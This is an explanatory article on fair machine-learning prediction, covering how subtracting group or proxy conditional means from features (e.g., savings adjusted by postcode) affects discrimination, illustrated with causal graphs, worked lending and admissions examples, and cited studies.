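# Adjusted features in fair prediction: subtracting conditional means to remove the influence of proxies

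## Proxies, conditional means and causal graphs

In machine learning, an adjusted feature is an input variable from which a modeller has subtracted a group average. For example, a lender who knows each applicant's savings can subtract the average savings in the applicant's postcode and pass only the difference to a model that predicts repayment. The operation belongs to fair prediction, a field in which researchers try to keep protected attributes from improperly influencing decisions about people. In United States law, these attributes include race, sex, religion and disability status. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) proved in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* that the subtraction removes the postcode's influence on the prediction under certain conditions, but warned that in general it does not.

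A simpler precaution is to delete the protected attribute from the data. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postal codes. Fifteen features remained, including the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first version of the model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58% of Dutch ones. Among people whose applications did not warrant investigation, it flagged 43.88% of the non-Dutch and 25.86% of the Dutch.

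This gap could have arisen without the model reconstructing nationality from the fifteen features. The published rates imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones were labelled "investigation worthy", and any reasonably accurate model would reproduce part of that difference. The labels are suspect, though, because the training data came from caseworkers' past investigations and the city admitted that its labelling left room for subjective interpretation. Still, the case shows that deletion did not even out the flags. The city then reweighted the training data, which closed most of the gap in testing, and ran a live pilot in 2023. In the pilot, wrongful flags fell more heavily on Dutch applicants and on women, and the city stopped it that November.

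### How a deleted attribute comes back

Fitting a model means choosing weights that lower its error on past outcomes. If group membership would lower that error but is left out, and the remaining columns jointly carry the same information, fitting puts weight on those columns instead. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this redundant encoding in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. In their example, visiting the website Pinterest correlated slightly with being female, far too weakly to classify anyone on its own, but a browsing history contains many such correlations.

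Weak proxies add up quickly. Suppose a feature is normally distributed in each of two equally large groups, with averages that differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. The best guess of a person's group from this feature alone is right about 54% of the time. With 100 such features, independent within each group, the best guess is right 84% of the time, and with 400, about 98%.

How much information about an omitted attribute can be recovered from the remaining features depends on how rich the data are. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, took 1,112 applications to a master's program, omitted gender and other explicit demographic fields, and converted the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts into text embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text). A linear model predicted the applicants' gender from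 these embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 50% is no better than chance. The figure is less surprising given that letters of recommendation are full of gendered pronouns, but Isley and colleagues also report that signals of gender often remain after redaction.

To measure how such signals affect predictions, they then added an artificial bias to the admissions scores, raising men's by *b* points on average and lowering women's by as much, and compared the model's predictions for male-presenting and female-presenting versions of the same application. By their formula, about 91% of the injected gap passes into the predictions, and the measured bias roughly matched the formula. Unexpectedly, the model favored the female-presenting version by 0.64 points (give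 or take 0.56) when they had injected no bias. They suggest that the embeddings miss some qualities that matter for admission and correlate with gender, so the model uses gender cues in their place. If so, proxies can make predictions depend on gender even when the labels are fair.

A table of bank records reveals much less. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, predicted gender from 30,000 Taiwanese credit records with an AUC of at most 0.65. Age and marital status were among the most useful inputs, and credit limit and the latest bill also helped. They present this as proof that deleting gender from the data fails, but the prediction is rather poor, and a lender with only these columns could not tell men from women with any confidence. So deletion may still be useful. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model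 Multiplicity* (2025) argues that leaving out group membership can reduce discrimination, since equally accurate models may treat groups quite differently.

### A lender and two postcodes

An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A lender has 1,000 applicants, half from each of two ethnic groups. Group membership is the protected attribute, A, with A = 1 for the group that has faced discrimination in the past and A = 0 for the other. Every applicant lives in one of two postcodes, North or South, and the postcode is the proxy, P. The feature, X, is the applicant's savings in thousands of euros. The outcome, Y, is whether the applicant repays the loan, which the lender learns only years later. The prediction, R, is the model's output, in this case an estimated chance of repayment.

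Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as an observable variable that the protected attribute influences and that should not affect the prediction. This definition combines a causal claim (past housing discrimination steered members of one group toward South) with a judgment (nobody should pay more for a loan because of an address). The judgment cannot be made from the data alone, so somebody has to decide which variables count as proxies. Other writers use the word more loosely. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) points out that "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" may mean only that the two correlate, whereas saying that a scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race is a claim about how the model works. Tschantz concludes that there is no one clear definition.

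The main reason to separate the proxy from the attribute is that it is hard to say what changing a person's ethnicity would mean, while a change of postcode is an ordinary event.

Proxies of this kind occur in real lending models. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest settled with the Massachusetts attorney general, who had objected to its model's use of the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's school. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025), the attorney general alleged that this input made the lender more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones.

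### Conditional means and residuals

The school default rate in the Earnest case is itself an example of a conditional mean: the average of one variable among people who share a value of another. The notation for the average of X among people with a given value of P is E[X | P]. Suppose the invented lender's records look like this:

| Group | Postcode | Applicants | Average savings (thousand euros) |
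|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | North | 400 | 10 |
| A = 0 | South | 100 | 8 |
| A = 1 | North | 100 | 6 |
| A = 1 | South | 400 | 4 |

The conditional mean for North is the average over its 500 residents, (400 × 10 + 100 × 6) / 500 = 9.2. For South, it is (100 × 8 + 400 × 4) / 500 = 4.8. The conditional mean is a lookup table with one entry per postcode.

The adjusted feature is the applicant's savings, X, minus the mean savings in their postcode. An applicant with savings of 7 in North gets 7 − 9.2 = −2.2, and one with the same savings in South gets 7 − 4.8 = +2.2. The adjusted feature averages zero within each postcode, so its average no longer differs between North and South.

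The residual is closely related to the adjusted feature. A regression of X on P finds the formula that predicts X from P with the smallest average squared error, and the residual is X minus the formula's prediction. With only two postcodes, a straight line can pass through the average of X in each, so the residual equals the adjusted feature. If North is coded as 0 and South as 1, the fitted line is 9.2 − 4.4P.

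The two quantities can differ when the proxy takes more than two values. For example, three equally populous districts, numbered 0, 1 and 2 by distance from the center, might have average savings of 9, 5 and 4. The best straight line is 8.5 − 2.5P, which gives fitted values of 8.5, 6 and 3.5. The residuals therefore average +0.5 in the inner and outer districts and −1 in the middle one, so their average still depends on the district. A regression that allows each district its own level reproduces the district averages and makes the two quantities equal again.

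### Causal graphs and interventions

This arithmetic does not depend on why savings differ between postcodes. Kilbertus and colleagues use causal graphs to reason about those causes. A causal graph is a diagram with one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, in which following the arrows never leads back to the same node. A directed path follows the arrows forward from one node to another. In the lending example, the graph has arrows from A to P, from A to X and from P to X. The savings X feed into the prediction R, so one directed path is A → P → X → R. The prediction has arrows coming in from the model's inputs and none going out.

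Structural equations fill in the details. Each one sets a variable equal to some function of its direct causes plus a noise term, which stands for everything the graph leaves out. For savings in the example, with P = 1 for South, the equation could be

X := 10 − 2P − 4A + N

where the noise N averages zero and has no connection with P or A. Living in South costs an applicant 2 (rents and insurance are higher there, say), and belonging to the group A = 1 costs 4 by other routes, such as lower wages. The sign := marks an assignment, which works in one direction only: a change in P changes X, and a change in X leaves P alone. A further equation assigns the postcode, placing 80% of the group A = 1 in South and 20% of the group A = 0. Together the two equations produce exactly the averages in the table.

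The attribute A is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them correlated whether or not one affects the other. Even if living in South had not reduced anyone's savings, its residents would still have had less in the bank on average, because more of them belong to the group with lower wages.

An intervention, written do(P = p), sets the postcode from outside the model. It replaces the equation that assigns postcodes with the constant p, which removes every arrow pointing into P from the graph. Everything else stays the same, including who belongs to which group and how savings respond to a postcode. The interventional mean, E[X | do(P = p)], is the average X would have under this intervention.

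Now compare the two kinds of average. To observe that someone lives in South is to learn something about the person's group, since 80% of South's residents have A = 1. If the lender could instead move all 1,000 applicants to South, the address would carry no such information: half of the people there would belong to each group. Tschantz explains the difference between conditioning and intervening in these terms: an observed value is evidence about whatever goes along with it, and an intervention breaks those associations. In the formulas only the weights change:

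E[X | P = South] = 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.8

E[X | do(P = South)] = 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6

For North the weights shift the other way, and the results are these:

| | North | South | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed mean, E[X \| P] | 9.2 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Interventional mean, E[X \| do(P)] | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The postcode accounts for 2 of the 4.4. The other 2.4 comes from the different make-up of the two neighborhoods. It is the difference of 4 between the groups multiplied by the 60-point difference in group shares between the neighborhoods. A lender who subtracts the observed means removes all 4.4.

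The lender could compute the interventional means only because the graph was given in advance. Suppose instead that savings determine where people can afford to live, so the arrow between P and X points the other way. The records could be identical, but moving people to South would not change their savings, and the interventional mean would be 7 (the average over all 1,000 applicants) for both postcodes. Subtracting the observed means would still produce the same adjusted feature.

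What does subtracting a conditional mean remove from a feature, and from the predictions a model makes with it? When is that what we want to remove?

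## Adjusted features and what subtracting a mean guarantees

The lender can also adjust savings for the protected attribute itself, which gives U = X − E[X | A] instead of X − E[X | P]. Kilbertus and colleagues call such variables "regressed out features". The statistics work the same way in both cases, so writing them for A is enough.

### Computing the adjusted feature

The lender doesn't know the true conditional means and has to estimate them. The procedure has four steps:

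1. Compute the average of X in each group of the training data.
2. Store these averages in a table.
3. Subtract the right average from each training value, and fit the model to the differences.
4. For each new applicant, look up the stored average for their group, subtract it, and pass the result to the model.

In the lending example, the table would hold 9.6 for the group A = 0 and 4.4 for the group A = 1. The lender uses these stored averages and doesn't recompute them from new applicants, because recomputing would make a person's score depend on who else applied that day.

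Step 4 requires the lender to know each new applicant's group, as well as the groups of the applicants in the training data. If the group is ethnicity and the application form doesn't ask for it, or the applicant declines to answer, the lender can't look up the group's average. A proxy such as postcode is easier to use because it is already on the form, but a postcode with no applicants in the training data has no stored average.

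Subtracting group means is also the smallest change that makes the group averages equal. *FairProp* (2026), a method for data about networks, finds the values closest to the original ones, in total squared distance, whose averages agree across all subgroups. Shifting everyone in a group by the same amount moves the group's average with the least squared distance, and the total is smallest when every group is moved to the overall average. The solution is therefore the adjusted feature plus the overall average (7 for the lender), and adding this constant makes no difference to a model with an intercept.

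### Small groups and several attributes

An average from n people has a standard error of about s/√n, where s is the standard deviation within the group. For a group of 25 with a standard deviation of 10, that is 10/5 = 2. The lender can't see this error in the training data, because the adjusted values of those 25 people average exactly zero by construction. Future members of the group will typically average about 2 above or below zero. To reduce the standard error to 0.2, the lender would need 2,500 people. Someone who is alone in their group gets an adjusted value of exactly zero in training, whatever their savings.

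Combining several attributes quickly produces small groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 1,000 applicants would average 25 per combination.

Adjusting for one attribute after the other needs far fewer averages, but the second subtraction can undo the first. Suppose the lender first subtracts the postcode averages, 9.2 for North and 4.8 for South, and then subtracts the ethnic group averages of what is left (+1.28 and −1.28). Both ethnic groups now average zero, but North averages −0.77 and South +0.77. Because ethnicity and postcode are correlated, subtracting the ethnic group averages also shifts the postcode averages.

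A joint regression on both attributes solves this problem. Its residuals average zero in each postcode and in each ethnic group, but their averages can still differ between combinations. If four equally large combinations of sex and ethnicity have averages of 10, 6, 6 and 6, the best additive fit is 9, 7, 7 and 5, which leaves residuals of +1, −1, −1 and +1. These average zero for men, for women and for each ethnic group, but not for any combination of sex and ethnicity. To make the residuals average zero in every combination, the lender has to subtract a separate average for each one and accept the sampling error.

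### Why every linear score has equal group averages

Setting sampling error aside, the main guarantee takes one line to prove. Within the group A = a, the conditional mean is a constant, so

E[U | A = a] = E[X | A = a] − E[X | A = a] = 0.

Now suppose the lender adjusts several features in this way and combines them in a linear score, R = c + w₁U₁ + … + w_dU_d. Averages pass through sums and constant multiples, so

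E[R | A = a] = c + w₁·0 + … + w_d·0 = c

in every group. This holds for any choice of weights, so the lender can fit them purely for accuracy and the average scores will still be equal. It also doesn't matter what shape the distributions have or how the features relate to each other.

The proof requires every input to be adjusted. In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026) show what can happen otherwise. They studied a neural network that predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly, and erased the group difference from the network's internal record of the student. Most of the gap in the predictions remained because the output also used the skill that the next question tests.

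The score must also be linear, and a logistic regression is linear only in the log-odds. Suppose the predicted log-odds of default are normally distributed with a mean of −2 in both groups, but with a standard deviation of 2 in the first and 1 in the second. The average predicted chance of default is then about 22% in the first group and 16% in the second. A lender who sets interest rates by predicted default would charge the first group more on average, even though the adjustment worked as intended.

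### Uncorrelated, mean independent, independent

"No association" between a feature and an attribute can mean three different things:

| Condition | Definition | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | Cov(U, A) = 0 | A straight-line trend of U in A |
| Mean independent | E[U \| A = a] is the same for every a | Any difference between group averages |
| Independent | U has the same distribution in every group | Any difference at all |

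Independence implies mean independence, which implies zero correlation, but neither implication holds in reverse. For the three districts numbered by distance from the center, a straight-line regression left average residuals of +0.5, −1 and +0.5. These residuals are uncorrelated with district number because they have no upward or downward trend, but they are not mean independent of it because their average is lower in the middle district than in the others.

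With only two groups, zero correlation and mean independence are equivalent. The covariance is p₀p₁Δ, where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population and Δ is the difference between their averages, so it is zero exactly when the averages are equal.

Subtracting the conditional mean guarantees mean independence but, in general, nothing stronger. Some fairness criteria require more. A common one is demographic parity, which *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) defines as predictions having the same distribution in both groups.

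Two groups can still differ after the averages of all their features have been made equal. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) tested this on three standard datasets: Adult (US census records used to predict income), COMPAS (criminal defendants in the United States) and ACS (a newer census dataset, from California). In each dataset, they matched the two groups so that the averages of all features agreed exactly, which guarantees that any score linear in those features has the same average in both groups. A test that compares whole distributions still distinguished the groups in all three datasets (p = 0.001).

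On the other hand, another of their estimates suggests that differences in averages make up most of the difference between the groups. With all averages equalized, 3 to 7% of a squared measure of the distance between the distributions remained, and they mostly couldn't distinguish this remainder from noise. So mean independence may remove most of the difference between the groups on average, but it can still fail badly for a particular decision.

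### A cutoff after subtraction

Suppose a college admits students by test score. Scores are normally distributed in both groups, with mean 50 and standard deviation 10 in group 0, and mean 40 and standard deviation 5 in group 1. The college subtracts each group's mean from its members' scores, so both groups now average zero, and admits everyone with an adjusted score of at least 8.

In group 0, a score of +8 is 8/10 = 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and 21.2% of a normal distribution lies above that point. In group 1, it is 8/5 = 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and 5.5% lies above it, so a cutoff of +8 gives the two groups different acceptance rates even though their averages are equal.

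| Cutoff on the adjusted score | Admitted from group 0 | Admitted from group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 78.8% | 94.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +8 | 21.2% | 5.5% |
| +12 | 11.5% | 0.8% |

Which group does better depends on how selective the college is. The group with the wider spread has more people at both extremes, so it gains from a high cutoff and loses from a low one.

Subtracting the means narrowed the gap between the groups. With raw scores and a cutoff of 58, the college would have admitted the same 21.2% of group 0 but only about 0.02% of group 1. The remaining gap is still large by the four-fifths rule of thumb in US hiring guidelines, under which the lower selection rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. Here it is 26%. Sampling error can also shift the rates. If the college's stored mean for group 0 is off by up to 2 in either direction, the acceptance rate in that group can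 be anywhere from 15.9% to 27.4%.

In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) analyzed the same effect in a model where both groups have the same distribution of true quality, but the decision maker measures one group with more noise. Selecting the candidates with the highest estimates then underrepresents the low-noise group when fewer than half of all candidates are selected, and the high-noise group when more than half are. They proved that requiring equal selection rates raises the average true quality of the people selected, because the top scores in the noisier group depend more on luck.

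This argument works only if the extra spread is noise. If students in group 0 really vary more in ability, equal rates would mean turning away better students for weaker ones. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the extra spread comes from noise or ability.

In this example, the college could equalize the rates by also dividing each adjusted score by its group's standard deviation, since two normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviation are identical. If the scores weren't normally distributed, the college would have to match the whole distributions, as quantile matching does.

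### Estimating an attribute that nobody recorded

All of this assumes that the modeller knows everyone's group. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, drop that assumption and subtract means for an attribute that they estimate from the other data. Their method runs as follows:

1. Choose some predictors whose distribution probably differs between the groups. For gender in the Adult data, these are age, relationship status and marital status.
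2. Fit a mixture model to them. This model assumes that each person belongs to one of K hidden classes and that each class has its own distribution of the chosen predictors. An algorithm called expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between two calculations. It uses the current distributions to compute each person's probability of belonging to each class, and then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the distributions and the class sizes.
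3. Regress every predictor on the final probabilities and keep the residuals.
4. Fit the prediction model to the residuals and the class probabilities together, while limiting how much the predictions may vary with the probabilities.

Step 3 is a soft version of subtracting group means. If every probability were 0 or 1, the regression's fitted values would be the class averages and the residuals would be adjusted features.

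For a numerical outcome, step 4 lets the class probabilities explain at most a share ε of the predictions' variance. Setting ε = 0 leaves only the residuals. For a yes-or-no outcome, Lin and Booth instead add a penalty, with weight λ, on the covariance between the predicted chances and the class probabilities.

The algorithm in step 2 finds whichever classes best explain the chosen predictors, and these could just as well be married and unmarried people as men and women. Sometimes the data can't determine the classes. For example, a single yes-or-no predictor gives one observable frequency, but a two-class model of it has three unknowns. Lin and Booth show that determining two classes takes at least three yes-or-no predictors, or two predictors with four levels each, and even that may not be enough.

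When they are unsure which predictors to use, they try several and, for numerical outcomes, keep the estimate that gives the most accurate predictions. This seems to me a risky way to choose an estimate of a protected attribute.

 An estimate that has little to do with the true attribute removes little useful information, so it also costs little accuracy.

### The predictive power that subtraction removes

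Lin and Booth also calculate how much accuracy the subtraction costs when the true attribute is available. In the simplest case, X averages μ in the group A = 1 and 0 in the other group, with variance σ² within each. A share p of people have A = 1. The outcome is Y = β₀ + βX plus noise with variance τ². The total variance of Y is then

V = β²p(1 − p)μ² + β²σ² + τ².

The first term comes from the difference between the groups, the second from differences within them, and the third from noise. R² is the share of V that a regression explains:

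R² with the original feature = (β²p(1 − p)μ² + β²σ²) / V

R² with the adjusted feature = β²σ² / V

So the subtraction removes exactly the between-group term. It removes nothing when the groups have the same average, and nearly everything that made X useful when their averages are far apart. In a simulation with p = 0.7 and two further predictors unrelated to the attribute, Lin and Booth report that R² after adjustment settles at 0.13 for μ = 6 and 0.052 for μ = 10. (These values match their formula if σ² is 1, not the 2 they state.) Without the adjustment, the same formula gives 0.97 and 0.99.

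Hounzinhin and colleagues reach a compatible result from a more general starting point. They consider the best possible predictor that can't use the group, and ask how much its mean squared error must rise to make the average predictions equal. The minimum is

p₀p₁Δ² / S,

where Δ is the gap in average predictions and S is the share of the variance in group membership that the features explain. When the features reveal the group completely, S = 1 and the cost is p₀p₁Δ². This is the same as Lin and Booth's between-group term, since Δ = βμ in their example. For the same gap, a predictor whose features explain only a quarter of the variance in membership pays four times as much. Knowing the attribute makes it cheaper to equalize the averages.

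### Results on Adult and COMPAS

Lin and Booth tested the full method on two datasets, Adult and COMPAS. In Adult, the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, and the attribute is gender. In COMPAS, the task is to predict reoffending, and the attribute is race, reduced to two categories. The estimates of the attribute were mediocre, with an AUC of 0.70 for gender in Adult and 0.62 for race in COMPAS, where 0.5 is chance. The table shows averages over five random splits of the data. "Gap" is the difference between groups in the predictions.

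| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult gap | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.856 | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.171 |
| Deleting related features | 0.801 | 0.071 | 0.595 | 0.185 |
| Constraint using the true attribute | 0.845 | 0.058 | 0.674 | 0.122 |
| Lin and Booth, λ = 0.3 | 0.837 | 0.058 | 0.678 | 0.132 |

The method did better than deleting the related features on both datasets, and nearly as well as the constraint that uses the true attribute. The gap on Adult fell by about a third, from 0.089 to 0.058, though Lin and Booth describe it as near zero. The gap on COMPAS fell by a little under a quarter. The largest difference in error rates between groups also fell, from 0.046 to 0.025 on Adult and from 0.242 to 0.130 on COMPAS.

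There are two reasons not to credit these improvements to the subtraction alone. The model in step 4 gets the class probabilities back as inputs, so the penalty has to keep it from using them, and the results reflect both the residuals and the penalty. Lin and Booth also define the gap for their own method between estimated groups, which makes it hard to compare with the gap between men and women that other methods leave.

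### What errors in the estimated attribute do to the guarantee

In the example with mean test scores of 50 and 40, suppose the groups are equally large and the college has to guess each student's group. Its guesses are right 85% of the time in both groups, and its mistakes are unrelated to the scores. The students it labels as group 0 then average 0.85 × 50 + 0.15 × 40 = 48.5, and those it labels as group 1 average 41.5. After the college subtracts these averages, the adjusted scores average zero in each labelled group.

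The adjusted means still differ between the true groups. The adjustment subtracts an average of 0.85 × 48.5 + 0.15 × 41.5 = 47.45 points from members of group 0, which leaves their mean at +2.55. The mean for group 1 is −2.55. The remaining gap of 5.1 points is more than half the original gap of 10, although there is no gap between the groups as the college recorded them.

In general, with errors of this kind, the adjustment leaves a share 1 − r² of the gap, where r is the correlation between the estimate and the true attribute. Labels that are right 95% of the time leave 19% of the gap. Lin and Booth's estimate on Adult has an AUC of 0.70. If an estimate with that AUC follows a normal distribution with the same spread in each of two equally large groups, r² is about 0.12, and nearly nine tenths of the gap would remain.

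Mixture models can do better than this for some features, because their errors are related to the data. Suppose the model is correct, so that its output is the true probability of membership given the chosen predictors. Hounzinhin and colleagues use the fact that any function of those predictors has the same covariance with this probability as with actual membership. Regressing the chosen predictors on the probability leaves residuals that have zero covariance with it, and therefore zero covariance with membership too. With two groups, this means the residuals have the same average in each group, even if most individual guesses of membership are poor.

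But it holds only for the predictors used in the mixture model, and only if the model is right. Other features, such as hours worked in the Adult data, can keep much of their gap. Without records of the true attribute, nobody can check either condition. Lin and Booth acknowledge that estimation error, a wrong model or poorly separated classes may limit the protection for the true groups.

Even a small sample with the true attribute would help a lot. Hounzinhin and colleagues prove that a correction built from an imperfect group score can remove the whole gap in average predictions if the modeller scales it by the score's covariance with true membership. In the college example, the amounts subtracted for the two labels would have to differ by 14.3 points instead of 7. For the best predictor, this adds roughly twice as much squared error as a correction based on everyone's true group. The correction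 also has to work for new people. When Hounzinhin and colleagues tested one on new classes from the learning platform Eedi, it removed at least 80% of the gap in four of five splits of the data.

Estimating people's groups also distorts measurements of the gap between groups. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) analyzed lending audits that guess each applicant's race. Earlier studies had overestimated disparities when they used a probability threshold to assign each person to a group, while weighting each person by the probabilities led to an underestimate. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) notes that weighting reduces the overestimate if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that among people given a 70% chance of belonging to a group, about 70% do.

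A wrong guess about a person's group matters to that person even when the averages are correct. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) advises against inferring a protected attribute where the guess would affect decisions about individuals, partly because some people will get the wrong label. At the college, a student from group 1 with a score of 50 gets an adjusted score of +8.5 and is admitted if the label is right, but gets +1.5 and misses the cutoff if it is wrong.

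## Proxy discrimination as the effect of an intervention

Kilbertus and colleagues work with proxies instead of the protected attribute for two reasons. Group membership is sometimes recorded incorrectly, and it is hard to say what changing a person's race would mean, let alone to change it in a randomized trial.

The modeller then has to decide which influences of the attribute are objectionable. For proxies, Kilbertus and colleagues take the "benevolent" viewpoint, which allows the attribute to influence the prediction along any path that doesn't run through a proxy. (Their "skeptic" viewpoint allows only paths through variables that someone has expressly approved.) In the lending example, lower wages in the group A = 1 are therefore allowed to lower an applicant's score, but an address in South is not. A lender who also finds the wage gap unfair, but doesn't list wages as a proxy, will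 get no correction for it.

### Potential and actual proxy discrimination

Kilbertus and colleagues' first definition depends only on the graph. A variable shows *potential* proxy discrimination if it isn't itself a proxy and a directed path leads to it from the attribute through a proxy. Savings meet this definition because of the path A → P → X. A cautious lender could drop every such feature, but in this example that would leave nothing to predict from.

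They call it "potential" because influences along different paths can cancel. Their main definition therefore uses an intervention. A prediction R is free of proxy discrimination if its distribution stays the same whatever value we set the proxy to:

Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′.

If the lender used savings as the score, this condition would fail, because the average score would be 8 if everyone were in North and 6 if everyone were in South.

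A weaker version, no proxy discrimination *in expectation*, compares only the averages:

E[R | do(P = p)] = E[R | do(P = p′)] for all p and p′.

Kilbertus and colleagues count a variable as a proxy only if the attribute influences it, and some researchers dispute this definition. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, object that the religion of an applicant's parents is an excellent proxy for the applicant's own religion, although it is a cause of the applicant's religion, not an effect. Tschantz gives the example of an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs and selects for willingness to gather shopping carts. Good health influences both healthcare costs and this willingness, but neither causes the other.

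These are good objections to the definition of a proxy, but they hardly weaken the method. The attribute A doesn't appear in the interventional condition, so a modeller can apply the condition to the parents' religion just as well as to a postcode.

In insurance, "proxy discrimination" can instead mean a kind of omitted-variable bias. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) uses the term this way, for cases where a pricing variable picks up influence that belongs to the protected characteristic because the model leaves that characteristic out. Draft rules from Colorado's insurance regulator would test for variables whose coefficients shift between two models. This test compares regressions and doesn't estimate the effect of an intervention, such as a customer moving house.

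### Cancelling the proxy in a linear model

Kilbertus and colleagues work through an example in which every equation is linear:

P := αA + N_P

X := γA + βP + N_X

R := λ_P P + λ_X X

The attribute and the two noise terms are independent of each other. The numbers α, β and γ describe the world, and the modeller chooses the weights λ_P and λ_X. The aim is to find the weights that leave R free of proxy discrimination.

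First, intervene on the proxy, which replaces its equation with P := p. Then substitute the equation for X into the one for R:

R = λ_P p + λ_X (γA + βp + N_X) = (λ_P + λ_X β) p + λ_X (γA + N_X).

The last term has the same distribution for every p, because the intervention doesn't touch A or N_X. The term before it is a constant that shifts the whole distribution of R up or down. Two different values of p give the same distribution only if this shift is zero for both, so the weights have to satisfy

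λ_P = −λ_X β.

Putting this back into the equation for R gives

R = λ_X (X − βP).

The modeller can still choose λ_X to make the predictions as accurate as possible, but every permitted score is a multiple of X − βP. Increasing the proxy P by one unit adds λ_X β to the score through X, and the term −λ_X βP subtracts the same amount.

The result does not depend on α, the strength with which the attribute steers people toward a proxy value, because the intervention deletes the equation for P. For the same reason, that equation doesn't have to be linear, so the result also covers the lender example, where postcode takes only two values. There β = −2, so the permitted scores are multiples of X + 2P, and the lender adds 2 to the savings of everyone in South to make up for what living there costs them.

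For the lender, X + 2P equals 10 − 4A + N. Its average is 10 in the group A = 0 and 6 in the group A = 1, a gap of 4, compared with 5.2 in the raw savings. The correction removed the 1.2 that came from where people live and left the 4 that came from wages, which is acceptable under the benevolent viewpoint.

Including the postcode in the model makes this cancellation possible, but ordinary fitting won't produce it, so the modeller has to impose the constraint. Suppose repayment depends only on savings. A regression of repayment on postcode and savings then gives the postcode a weight of zero, and the score is a multiple of X, which still falls when someone moves to South.

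### When withholding the proxy is enough

Withholding the postcode means setting λ_P = 0, so the constraint becomes λ_X β = 0. Then either the postcode has no effect on savings (β = 0), or the lender has to ignore savings as well (λ_X = 0).

The first possibility holds beyond linear models. Kilbertus and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that a model that doesn't receive the proxy is free of proxy discrimination if no directed path leads from the proxy to any feature. The proxy is then not a direct or indirect cause of any feature, so setting it doesn't change the distribution of the features or of any prediction made from them.

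This would apply to the lender if savings determined where people can afford to live. Deleting the postcode would then be the right remedy. Adding 2 for South would do harm, because it would make the score depend on the address.

### Two people with the same savings

Kilbertus and colleagues also define an individual version of their criterion, which compares people with the same features:

Pr(R | do(P = p), X = x) = Pr(R | do(P = p′), X = x) for all x, p and p′.

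When a model's only inputs are P and X, this means the score must not change with the postcode once savings are fixed. A lender who withholds the postcode from the model meets this requirement automatically. The corrected score X + 2P violates it, because an applicant with savings of 7 scores 7 in North and 9 in South.

No useful linear score satisfies both criteria when the postcode affects savings. The individual version requires λ_P = 0, and the original version then requires λ_X = 0.

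Tschantz describes the same disagreement between published definitions. Datta and colleagues' definition changes the proxy while holding the model's other inputs fixed, so it would classify X + 2P as proxy discrimination. But it does not classify a model that ignores the proxy and uses an exact copy of it instead as discriminatory. Kilbertus and colleagues' definition lets the other inputs respond to the change in the proxy, so it does classify that model as discriminatory, and it treats influences that cancel out as harmless.

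In the lender's case, there is a good argument for accepting the cancellation. According to the model, an applicant in South with savings of 7 would have had 9 in North. The individual version compares this applicant with someone in North who has 7 and is worse off in every respect other than the address. But the argument depends on an accurate estimate of β. If living in South actually lowers savings by 1 and the lender adds 2, applicants in South get an undeserved advantage of 1.

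### Additive effects

The linear result extends to any model, however complicated, as long as the proxy's effect on the feature is additive. That means we can write

X = g(W) + h(P),

where W stands for all the causes of X other than P, traced back to their origins. For the lender, W consists of A and N, with g(W) = 10 − 4A + N and h(P) = −2P. If the postcode affected savings partly through rent, we would first substitute the equation for rent, so that h(P) contains the effect along every path.

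Theorem 2 in Kilbertus and colleagues then says that any prediction of the form

R = r(X − E[X | do(P)])

is free of proxy discrimination, whatever the function r. To prove it, set P = p. This leaves the distribution of W alone, so the interventional mean is

E[X | do(P = p)] = E[g(W)] + h(p).

Subtract this from X = g(W) + h(p), and h(p) cancels:

X − E[X | do(P = p)] = g(W) − E[g(W)].

The right-hand side doesn't contain p. The adjusted feature therefore has the same distribution under every intervention, and so does any function of it.

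Kilbertus and colleagues state the theorem only for a linear effect, h(P) = μP, but the proof works for any h. The general version matters for postcodes because they have no natural order, so a linear effect isn't meaningful when there are more than two. In that case, h is a table with one entry per postcode.

The paper's proof also implicitly sets the average of g(W) to zero, but for the lender this average is 8. This causes no error, because the leftover is a constant and r can absorb it. The nonzero average is why the adjusted savings are X + 2P − 8 and not X + 2P.

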